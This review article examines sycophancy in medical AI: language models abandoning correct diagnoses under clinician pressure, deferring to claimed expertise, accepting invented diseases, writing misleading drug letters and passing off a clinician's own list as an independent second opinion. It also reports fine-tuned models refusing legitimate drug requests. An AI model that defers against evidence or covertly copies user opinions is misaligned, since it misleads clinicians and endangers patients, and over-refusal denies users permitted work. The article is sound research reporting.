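# Sycophancy and honesty in medical AI and their effect on clinicians' reliance

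## AI systems as advisers to clinicians

A medical AI model is sycophantic when it shifts its answers towards what the user believes or wants and away from what the evidence supports. The user is often a doctor or nurse who has already formed an opinion about a patient and asks the system for a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a second opinion. If the clinician's opinion is wrong, the system can prevent harm only if it contradicts that opinion and the clinician acts on the contradiction. However, language models often defer to mistaken users, and clinicians reject some correct contradictions and accept some wrong ones.

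The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output. For example, software flags a possible lung cancer on an X-ray or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises it. Sycophancy arises mainly when these roles are reversed and the system reviews the clinician's opinion.

### Image classifiers and language models

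Clinicians take advice from two different kinds of AI system. One is the image classifier, which analyses scans or photographs. Its developers train it on images that experts have labelled. For a new image, it computes a score for each finding it can detect, such as 0.87 for a lung nodule, and the software marks the spot when the score passes a threshold. A classifier can be wrong, but its input does not normally include the clinician's opinion, so it marks the same scan the same way whoever is reading it and cannot change its result to agree with them.

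A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text in the conversation so far. If a clinician has typed "I think this is pneumonia", those words affect the probability of everything the model writes next. Some language models also accept images, so the boundary between them and image-analysis systems is no longer sharp, and a radiologist can dispute a model's reading of a scan in conversation with it.

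Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI from January 2015 to October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading X-rays, endoscopy images and recordings of brain activity. Much of what researchers know about clinicians' reliance therefore comes from tools that mark an image, while the research on sycophancy concerns models that converse. Applying findings about one kind of system to the other requires inference, which is safer when the findings concern clinicians' psychology than when they concern the system's behaviour.

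The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) provides the best recent figures on use, based on responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Of these, 72% said they had brought at least one of 17 listed uses of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17% over the same period. That category could include both image classifiers and chatbots, which the survey did not separate.

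The clearest figures for classifiers alone come from radiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reported that 75% of radiology departments in the 2025 census of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists used AI clinically to identify features on scans. Figures for conversational systems are higher than the American Medical Association's. In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 92% used generative AI in clinical practice, 83% used ChatGPT, and 36% used OpenEvidence, a tool built for health care. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 52% of doctors reported using generative AI daily, though the company sells a product of this kind and has an interest in the number. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, since a doctor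 who types a query into ChatGPT between patients might not describe that as "incorporated" into the practice.

### Sycophancy, honesty and their neighbours

A medical AI system is honest when it gives its own best assessment and its real uncertainty, whether or not the user will welcome them. Sycophancy is one way of falling short of this, and an invented case helps distinguish it from other things it is easily confused with. A 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, a sharp pain when she breathes in and a slight fever. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, and needs an anticoagulant. Her symptoms also fit pneumonia, for which she would get antibiotics.

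A model that answers "pneumonia" to everyone who submits her case, whatever they believe, has made a plain error. A model that cites a shadow on an X-ray nobody took has hallucinated, or made up a fact. Either fault can combine with sycophancy, as when the made-up shadow supports the user's diagnosis, but both can occur when the user has no opinion. Politeness is a matter of tone. "Pneumonia is a reasonable thought, but the sudden onset makes a clot more likely" is both courteous and honest. A model that switches from pneumonia to embolism after the clinician mentions a swollen calf and a long flight has changed its answer for a good reason.

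Researchers can test a model for sycophancy by submitting the same case twice and changing only the user's stated opinion. The model is sycophantic if its answer shifts toward that opinion and away from the evidence.

A clinician's opinion is evidence, so a model can be justified in losing some confidence when a clinician disagrees with it. Suppose a model puts embolism at 80% and pneumonia at 20%, and the clinician, who is right 70% of the time in such cases, favours pneumonia. If their errors are independent, the odds on embolism should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 multiplied by 0.3/0.7), or a probability of 63%. An honest model would then express more doubt but still answer "embolism". The shift should be smaller if the clinician worked from the same notes as the model, because the opinion then adds less new information, and close to zero if the clinician merely repeats the opinion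 more firmly. A test that counts every loss of confidence as sycophancy will therefore overstate the problem.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way developers train conversational models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. People then compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those choices as a numerical reward, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers earn more reward. As a simplification, suppose an answer earns *a* points for being correct and *b* points for agreeing with the user. The same answer earns both when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, the correct answer earns only *a* and the agreeable one only *b*, so training favours agreement if *b* is larger. Raters who cannot check a medical answer cannot reliably reward its correctness, which makes *a*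 small on questions that require expertise, whereas anyone can recognise agreement and most people like it. Developers can work against this tendency by hiring expert raters or by rewarding the model for keeping to a correct answer when a mistaken user disagrees.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, which Strong and colleagues describe as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on expectations of how the system will perform. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Researchers measure it by whether the person accepts the advice or changes a decision because of it.

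Clinicians' trust in a chatbot can differ from their reliance on it. For example, a junior doctor on a night shift might consider the hospital's chatbot unreliable and rate it two out of five on a trust questionnaire. The doctor suspects that a breathless woman has pneumonia, but the chatbot answers that she has an embolism. The doctor still doubts the chatbot but orders a CT scan, because a missed clot can kill and the scan would settle the matter. The advice led to the scan even though the doctor didn't trust the chatbot. A colleague may rate the same chatbot five out of five but never use it.

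Much of the literature measures only stated trust. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-report, such as questionnaire scales, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the system's competence; some studies used several methods. The measures differ so much that the reviewers could not determine whether stated trust exceeds or falls short of actual reliance, or by how much. A finding that a feature "increases trust" therefore does not show whether clinicians make better decisions with it.

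Clinicians decide better with AI advice when they rely on it appropriately, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice against available evidence or one's own better judgement. AHRQ notes that this over-reliance is most likely under time pressure or a heavy workload. Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting a machine's advice even when it is right. One clinician can show both in a single shift, so an average acceptance rate doesn't by itself show whether the clinician accepted the right advice.

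### The four cases

Judging whether a clinician relied on a system appropriately requires knowing whether the clinician was right before seeing the advice and whether the advice was right. This gives four possible cases, which the table shows for the woman with the embolism.

| | Clinician suspects embolism (right) | Clinician suspects pneumonia (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **System's answer is embolism (right)** | **True confirmation.** They agree, and she gets the drug she needs. | **True conflict.** They disagree, and the system could catch the clinician's error. |
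| **System's answer is pneumonia (wrong)** | **False conflict.** They disagree, and the system could draw the clinician away from the right diagnosis. | **False confirmation.** They agree, and nothing prompts anyone to look for a clot. |

These terms come from an exchange about a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler had named three errors that can follow from such cases. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors…*, answered that looking only at errors is incomplete. In each of the four cases, the clinician can keep the original diagnosis or switch, which makes eight outcomes, four of them correct. Counting only the true conflicts that end badly, for example, leaves out those in which the clinician accepts the correction.

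Their task had two possible answers, so a clinician and a classifier that were both wrong necessarily agreed. In open-ended diagnosis, both can be wrong and still disagree. For example, the clinician might suspect pneumonia while the system's answer is a heart attack, and the patient has neither. The table has no cell for this case, although the disagreement may prompt the clinician to re-examine the patient.

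Sycophancy can turn a true conflict into a false confirmation. A model that assesses the woman's record without a hint answers "embolism", but when the clinician writes, "Looks like pneumonia to me, do you agree?", it agrees. The clinician then loses the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake, and may be worse off than with no system at all because the wrong diagnosis now seems to have independent support. AHRQ lists confirmation bias among the hazards of reviewing AI output, since clinicians may scrutinise an answer less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect.

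Sycophancy can also help. When a clinician correctly suspects embolism and the model would have answered "pneumonia", a sycophantic model drops its wrong answer and confirms the correct diagnosis. Whether sycophancy does net harm therefore depends on whether the clinician or the model is more often wrong when they disagree.

### Why accuracy raises the cost of agreement

Let *s* be the share of cases in which the system is right when nobody has suggested an answer, and *c* the share in which the clinician is right. Cases in which both are right count equally towards *s* and *c*, so true conflicts, where only the system is right, exceed false conflicts, where only the clinician is right, by *s* − *c*. If the system adopts the clinician's answer in a fraction *y* of their disagreements, and does so equally often in both kinds of conflict, its accuracy falls from *s* to *s* − *y*(*s* − *c*).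 The loss is zero when the system is only as accurate as the clinician, and it grows with the system's advantage. A system that always adopts the clinician's answer is exactly as accurate as the clinician.

In the melanoma data that Wies and colleagues tabulated, the classifier was right in 80% of readings, and the clinicians were right in 66% before they saw its advice. There were 359 true conflicts and 146 false ones.

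The gap between AI systems and physicians can be far wider. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October alongside a paper in *Science*, reports that a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references diagnosed 36% correctly, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives a figure of 22% for those without references. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

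The benchmark imitates the way a diagnosis unfolds. The physician or system has to refine its hypotheses step by step through questions and tests, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the project. MAI-DxO is software that runs on top of a language model. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts and decides what to ask and which tests to order as results come in. In the 2025 experiments, it raised the accuracy of ordinary models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average.

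The scores on the hard cases give an *s* − *c* of 47 points in the formula. Every 100 such patients would therefore produce at least 47 true conflicts, however much the physicians' mistakes overlapped with the system's. A version of the system that switched to the physician's diagnosis in half of all disagreements would score about 60% instead of 83%, and one that always switched would score 36%. These figures are calculated from the published scores, as Microsoft did not test how MAI-DxO responds to a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis.

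The 47 points also come from an unusual comparison, in which the cases were simulated and very hard, and the physicians were generalists working alone, without the specialists they would normally consult. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, similarly cautions that although language models now match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, most of the studies use written cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. On routine problems that clinicians nearly always get right, *s* − *c* will be small and agreement will usually be correct. Sycophancy mainly harms patients with harder problems, for whom a clinician is also most likely to want a second opinion.

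Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study will use real cases instead of simulated ones, but it will again measure the system and the physicians separately.

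## How often medical models give in to a mistaken user

How much accuracy a sycophantic system loses depends on how often it adopts the clinician's answer when the two disagree (the fraction *y* in the formula above). Researchers have estimated similar fractions for several dozen models, with results ranging from under 1% to 100%. Some models give in less often than others, but much of the spread comes from differences between the tests.

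In the simplest test, the user's first message contains the mistake. A researcher might send a model the breathless woman's record with the words "She has pneumonia, which antibiotic should I start?" and count how often the reply names an antibiotic without questioning the diagnosis. The test is easy to run because each case takes only one message. But a model may accept the false premise because it lacks the medical knowledge to spot the error, so the researcher also has to show that the model gets the case right when nobody suggests an answer.

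Researchers can rule out lack of knowledge as the cause of a wrong answer by letting the model answer first, keeping only the cases it gets right, and then objecting. For example, a model might correctly answer "embolism" and then switch to "pneumonia" after being told "I don't think that's right." Some answers would have changed even if the researcher had just sent the question again, because models' replies vary partly by chance.

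Testing with a single objection also can't show what happens when a user keeps arguing, so researchers write three or four objections, usually of increasing force, and record when the model first gives in. Small rates add up over such a series. A model with a 10% chance of giving in to each objection will have given in by the fourth in 34% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴).

### Requests that rest on a false claim

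In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. For example, Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so neither can be safer than the other. For each of 50 drugs, some common and some rare, the researchers asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. In the team's earlier work, all five models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to see that the request made no sense.

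Three OpenAI models, GPT-4 (June 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024), complied with all 50 requests. The smaller of Meta's two Llama 3 models, both released in April 2024, complied with 47. The larger did best, but refused only 21.

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference to how often the models refused. When the prompt permitted refusal, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models behaved much as before. A cue to recall how the brand and generic names relate helped GPT-4 and the smaller Llama most. With the permission and the cue together, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason, the larger Llama refused 46, and GPT-4o mini refused 31. The smaller Llama refused 33 without explaining what was wrong with them. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, whoever writes the cue has to know in advance which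 fact matters, and a clinician who knew that would not make the request.

The researchers therefore also tried fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. They trained GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama on 300 illogical drug requests paired with good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that were not among the examples. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, with the correct reason in 79% of cases. The Llama model's rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. The models also became more likely to refuse illogical requests outside medicine, such as those about writers and their pseudonyms, and their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

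A model trained to refuse more often can also refuse legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 requests that a model should fulfil, half of them based on real safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and the fine-tuned Llama fulfilled 12. The paper concludes that the training did not lead to over-rejection. Refusal rates of 25% and 40% are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, although 20 requests give only a rough estimate.

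The 100% compliance rate measures how often the models follow an instruction more than how often they defer to a user's opinion. The researchers did not ask the models whether Tylenol was more dangerous than acetaminophen, and the models might well have answered that question correctly. A clinician who wants a second opinion usually asks a question rather than giving an instruction.

### An objection after a correct answer

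Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how models respond to false claims about medical questions. They took 500 question-and-answer pairs from MedQuAD, a collection drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites. For each pair, a language model wrote a plausible false claim and a physician checked it. The user then made the claim either with the question in the first message or as an objection after the model had answered.

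The researchers also varied three other things:

- **The user's role:** physician, nurse, medical student or layperson.
- **The user's evidence:** none, one invented journal article, or an invented expert consensus with guidelines to match.
- **The verified answer:** present in or absent from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.

This makes 48 conditions. The researchers ran each one ten times per question on five models released between September 2024 and August 2025, for a total of 1.2 million trials. All five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

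Models gave in to 6.99% of objections, counting only cases in which their first answer had been right. When the false claim came in the first message, they adopted it in 2.53% of replies. Differences in wording and grading may explain part of this gap. In the first-message trials, the user ended by asking whether their understanding was correct, which invites the model to check, while the plainest objection opened with "I don't think that's right". After an objection, a substantial retreat from the right answer also counted as sycophancy, even if the model did not endorse the false claim. However, the first-message trials included questions that the models could not answer anyway, which would tend to raise that rate and narrow the gap.

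Compared with citing no evidence, citing an invented consensus raised the sycophancy rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in a first message but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% in an objection. To explain the difference, Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning that two of the models produce before replying. When the user cited invented sources, these models devoted 24.1% of their reasoning to the user's claims and credibility if they had already answered, and 18.2% if the sources came in the first message. Models may examine a citation more closely once they have worked through the medical question. This explanation is tentative because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its reply. The objections that cited evidence also used more forceful language. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave in more often to a single invented article than to no evidence.

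Putting the verified answer in the system prompt reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. This setup imitates a system that looks up a trusted source before replying, a common safeguard in medical products. Sycophancy in response to a first message fell from 3.73% to 1.34%, but the rate at which models gave up a correct answer after an objection fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. The second comparison understates the benefit because it counts only questions that models first answered correctly, and the verified answer added more of the difficult questions to that group. After adjustment for the question and the model, the odds of giving in to an objection were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer as with it.

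### Why SycEval found the opposite order

In *SycEval*, an earlier benchmark, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models from 2024 on mathematics and on medical questions, also from MedQuAD. They reported more sycophancy when the user's objection came before the model's answer (61.75% of cases) than when it came after (56.52%).

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a language model wrote a rebuttal to the tested model's answer. The researchers then either sent the rebuttal as the next message or put it before the question in a new conversation, where the tested model had not yet answered.

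*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that SycEval's objections before and after the model's answer differed in content as well as timing. SycEval used four strengths of objection. At the two weakest, an objection after the answer amounted to "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and offered no alternative. An objection before the answer had to name one, which gave the model something specific to adopt.

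The researchers wrote and tested the missing version, an objection that followed the answer and named an alternative, on three small open-weight models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. When the objections before and after the answer both named an alternative, the order reversed in three of five comparisons, with models giving in more after they had answered. This agrees with the results of Ping and colleagues, whose users stated the false claim in both positions. One of the three models, Qwen3-4B, did not fit the pattern. The audit cannot show how much of SycEval's original gap came from naming an alternative, because it used different models.

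The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues note that SycEval found no significant effect of timing on the medical questions. SycEval's overall rate of 58.19% also combines changes to a correct answer (43.52%) with changes to a wrong one (14.66%). Only the changes to a wrong answer resemble what Ping and colleagues measured.

### When the user claims to be an expert

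Clinicians often mention their profession when they consult a model, and this makes some models more likely to defer. In Ping and colleagues' trials, models gave in to 9.01% of objections that began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" and 5.05% of those that began "I read online that". Adjusted for the question and the model, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for the physician. The ratio of the raw rates is lower, about 1.8, because they combine questions that hardly ever produce sycophancy with questions that often do, which dilutes the effect of the role. The most sycophantic of the five models, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, gave in to a fifth of the physicians' objections.

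Some extra deference to physicians is defensible, since a physician's opinion is better evidence than something a layperson read online. That defence fits the other roles poorly, because claiming to be a medical student multiplied the odds of a model giving in by 2.19, while claiming to be a nurse practitioner multiplied them by only 1.23. This difference may come from the wording, since the student cited medical coursework and the nurse practitioner cited personal experience.

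Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, used multiple-choice exam questions to measure the effect of claimed expertise, because a computer can mark them without another model's judgement. They added "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong option to each question, trying every wrong option in turn. They counted how often a model chose the suggested option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint. Then they repeated the test with "I am a Medical Expert" in front.

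They also corrected for answers that change by chance. Suppose the right option is A, the user suggests C, and the model moves to C in 12% of cases and to B or D in 4%. Nobody suggested B or D, so those moves reflect instability of about 2% per option. Instability probably also accounts for about 2 percentage points of the moves to C, which leaves 10% as sycophancy. The paper's formula instead expresses instability as a share of the answers that changed, then subtracts it from a rate based on all answers, so it may remove too much when a model is erratic. It cuts the smallest Llama model's rate from 17% to zero, but changes the rate for most of the larger models by only a percentage point or two.

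The corrected rates for six large models, all released in 2024 or 2025, show how much a claim of expertise can matter:

| Model | Plain suggestion | User's message claims expertise | System prompt mentions the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4% | 27% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 3% | 15% | not reported |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 31% | 13% |
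| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The paper's text says GPT-5.2 gives in at most 5% of the time when the user claims expertise, but its table lists 17%. The table also shows an 11-point fall in accuracy, which fits the higher figure. The authors also argue that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to users who claim expertise. The evidence for this is unclear, because the detailed results list identical scores for the dedicated reasoning models whether or not the user claims expertise.

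In the last column, the statement that the model was assisting a medical expert appeared in the system prompt, the user's message contained only the plain suggestion, and most of the effect disappeared. Christophe and colleagues regard this as a dangerous fragility, since a model's reliability should not depend on where a doctor's job title appears. The result also suggests that a hospital could describe its users in the system prompt with less risk than if each doctor typed "I am a physician" into the conversation.

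### Pressure over several turns

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, subjected ten models to four objections in a row. The user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, then offered a personal anecdote and finally doubted the AI's competence. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The researchers introduced a metric called Resistance, the share of cases in which a model has not yet changed its answer:

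Resistance(*t*) = cases with no change up to objection *t* ÷ all cases

Researchers had previously summarised such tests by the average turn at which a model first changed its answer, which does not show how many answers changed at each turn. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same average, 2.21. But o4-mini kept 63.9% of its answers after the first objection and 24.7% after the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 53.4% and 28.7%.

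On 897 published case reports that called for a diagnosis, the three Gemini models kept 81% to 94% of their first answers after four objections. GPT-5 kept 83.3%, GPT-4o 38.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 4.7%. The comparison between companies was not entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking and capped their replies at 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), but left the other companies' models on default settings.

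Almost every model did worse on 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. After four objections, Resistance ranged from 7.7% for GPT-4o to 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Resistance counts every change of answer as a failure, even if the change is from wrong to right or the model later returns to its original answer. The researchers therefore also compared right and wrong first answers on the abstract questions. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models also abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The formula in the previous section assumed that a system yields equally often in true and false conflicts. If it yields more often when it is right, its accuracy falls further than the formula predicts.

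If the user's suggestion is always equally wrong, a stubborn model and an honest one can get the same score in such a test. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) varied how wrong the suggestion was. They rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases as first-person accounts and had a language model play the patient. Over three turns, the patient insisted on a diagnosis without adding any symptom or test result. When the diagnosis was wrong, it was a close alternative to the true one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". After each turn, the model under test ranked its five most likely diagnoses. The nine models tested ranged from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models that Anthropic and OpenAI offered when the study appeared in October 2026.

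A mistaken clinician is most likely to propose a disease similar to the correct one, as with pneumonia and embolism. Models were also most likely to accept these close alternatives, moving them to the top of their list in 32.1% of conversations, compared with 23.2% across close, unrelated and invented diseases combined. The newest models accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted close alternatives in 10.7% of conversations and invented diseases in 0%, while the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna were 15.7% and 2.8%. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, accepted invented diseases in half of conversations, and MedGemma, a version with additional medical training, did so in 26.2%.

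These rates exclude cases in which the model dropped its diagnosis for one the patient had not proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, well over twice as often as it adopted the patient's suggestion. Manoranjan and colleagues also included a patient who voiced doubt but named no disease. On average, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of these conversations, even though doubt alone gives almost no information about the patient's illness. High confidence gave limited protection. MedGemma, the steadiest model in this comparison, dropped 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 93.5%.

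Some of these changes did no harm, because the first diagnosis was often wrong, especially in the harder of the study's two sets of cases. On the easier set, drawn from medical licensing questions, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, after the user insisted on a close alternative diagnosis for three turns. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these figures may not hold for clinicians who use those modes.

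A model can also resist the first few objections and then give in. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of five-turn conversations with insistent patients, includes an example with GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the lowest rate after an objection in Ping and colleagues' trials. The conversation was about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, which risks an overdose. The model gave safe advice for three turns, then agreed with the patient after being challenged directly and shown outside material. A test with only one objection would have counted this conversation as a success.

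In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency patients who demanded tests and treatments that the Choosing Wisely campaign discourages as unnecessary. Across 1,875 encounters with 20 models, the rate of giving in ranged from 0% to 100%. Models agreed to unnecessary imaging more often (38.8%) than to opioid prescriptions (25.0%), and more capable models were not reliably better at refusing.

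### Why the rates run from under 1% to 100%

GPT-4o took part in several of these studies, possibly in slightly different versions. Its results in three of them show how far the rate can move when the model stays roughly the same and the test changes:

| Test | What counted as giving in | Rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Christophe and colleagues, plain suggestion | Choosing the suggested wrong option | 3% |
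| Christophe and colleagues, claimed expert | Choosing the suggested wrong option | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues, case reports | Any change of diagnosis within four objections | 61% |
| Kim and colleagues, research abstracts | Any change between "yes", "no" and "maybe" within four objections | 92% |
| Chen and colleagues | Writing the misleading letter | 100% |

Rates of giving in are lowest when the user disagrees in a single sentence and the study counts only switches to the user's own wrong answer. Kim and colleagues gave the model four chances to change its answer and counted any change, including corrections. The questions about abstracts made changing even easier, because a model that became slightly less certain could move from "yes" to "maybe". A model giving a diagnosis can more easily express doubt without abandoning its answer.

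The results also depend on the grader, which in most of these studies was another language model. *FIGS* (2026), a study of how to measure sycophancy over several turns, reports a rerun of SycEval on GPT-5.6 Luna with 400 mathematical and medical questions. At the strongest level of objection, GPT-4o graded 93 replies (23.2%) as sycophantic, while a Gemini model graded 40 (10.0%) that way. Kim and colleagues' models also appeared firmer when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as the grader, although the ranking of the three companies stayed the same. Ping and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B both as the grader and as one of the tested models, so the rate of 0.41% at which it gave in after an objection comes from its own grading. Its grades closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 480 trials, but a bias in its own favour remains possible.

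The choice of questions can affect measured sycophancy more than the choice of model. Ping and colleagues estimated that the odds of a sycophantic answer after an objection were about 16 times as high for a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average, and 5.6 times as high for a model one standard deviation more prone to it than average. The rate of sycophancy was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, 5.5% for symptoms and diagnosis, 3.3% for treatment, and 1.8% for general descriptions and prognosis. The same model will therefore appear far more sycophantic on a benchmark with many questions about prevalence than on one about treatment.

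## When a clinician's own opinion comes back as a second opinion

When a clinician objects to a model's diagnosis and the model replies "You're right, this is pneumonia", the clinician can at least see that it changed its answer in response. A model can also adopt a clinician's opinion without visibly agreeing. Suppose the doctor treating the breathless woman pastes in her record with three suspected diagnoses (pneumonia, bronchitis and pleurisy) and asks for an independent list. From the record alone, the model would have listed embolism, pneumonia and heart failure. With the doctor's notes in the prompt, it lists pneumonia, pleurisy, bronchitis and heart failure, with reasons for each. The reply doesn't mention the doctor's list, so the doctor may well conclude that a second reader studied the case and suspected the same diseases.

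Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, call this content steering. A clinician's diagnoses or plans appear in the model's answer more often than when the model works alone, and they are presented as if the model had reached them independently. The comparison is essential because two competent readers will often name the same diseases. In the example, the model lists pneumonia with or without the clinician's input, so only bronchitis and pleurisy count as steering.

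The paper treats content steering as distinct from sycophancy because a clinician can see agreement but can't see copying. In practice the two overlap. A model that drops embolism because the doctor left it out is also being sycophantic. If the model copies a correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, its answer improves, but the doctor still mistakes their own opinion for a second one.

### How closely the model's list follows the clinician's

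Lopez and colleagues built their test from 61 hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They cut each text off before the published discussion and gave it to the models in three versions:

- **Alone:** the case with no opinion attached.
- **With expert reasoning:** the case plus the possible diagnoses and next steps from the published discussion, including the correct diagnosis.
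- **With misleading reasoning:** the same list of diagnoses with the correct one deleted, plus next steps that an inexperienced doctor who had missed the diagnosis might propose.

The researchers tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before replying. They ran every version of every case 20 times. The newest models, from Google and Anthropic, date from late 2025. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct each model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

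The models' lists matched the expert clinician's more closely once the models had received the expert's reasoning. In the median configuration, the share of replies containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share containing at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Gemini 3 Pro changed least, repeating 7 to 11 percentage points more of the expert's items than it produced without that reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 53 points more of the expert's next steps.

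The system prompt came from an earlier trial with real doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw its analysis before they answered, and others entered their own answers first. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the system's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the physicians had just typed. The team then compared 29 encounters from each group. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the clinician had gone first, and in 24% when the AI had.

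In the AI-first group, the system had no clinician's answers to copy, so the team compared its lists with answers from physicians in the other group. The 3% therefore estimates how often the lists match by coincidence. The analysis was unplanned and covered only two of the trial's six cases. The 48% was 14 encounters and the 3% was one, so the size of the effect could be quite different on other cases, though coincidence is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

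The prompt in that trial included an instruction for the system to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. A language model can't reliably follow that instruction in a single conversation, because the physician's answers already influence everything it writes.

### What the model's list gains and loses

All 21 configurations included the correct diagnosis in their lists more often when the prompt contained expert reasoning, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, from 56.6% to 26.8%. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 44.5% to 27.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

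Nobody can tell how much of the 20.4 points reflects better reasoning. The expert's list always contained the right answer, so a model could score 100% by copying the whole list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate better reasoning from copying.

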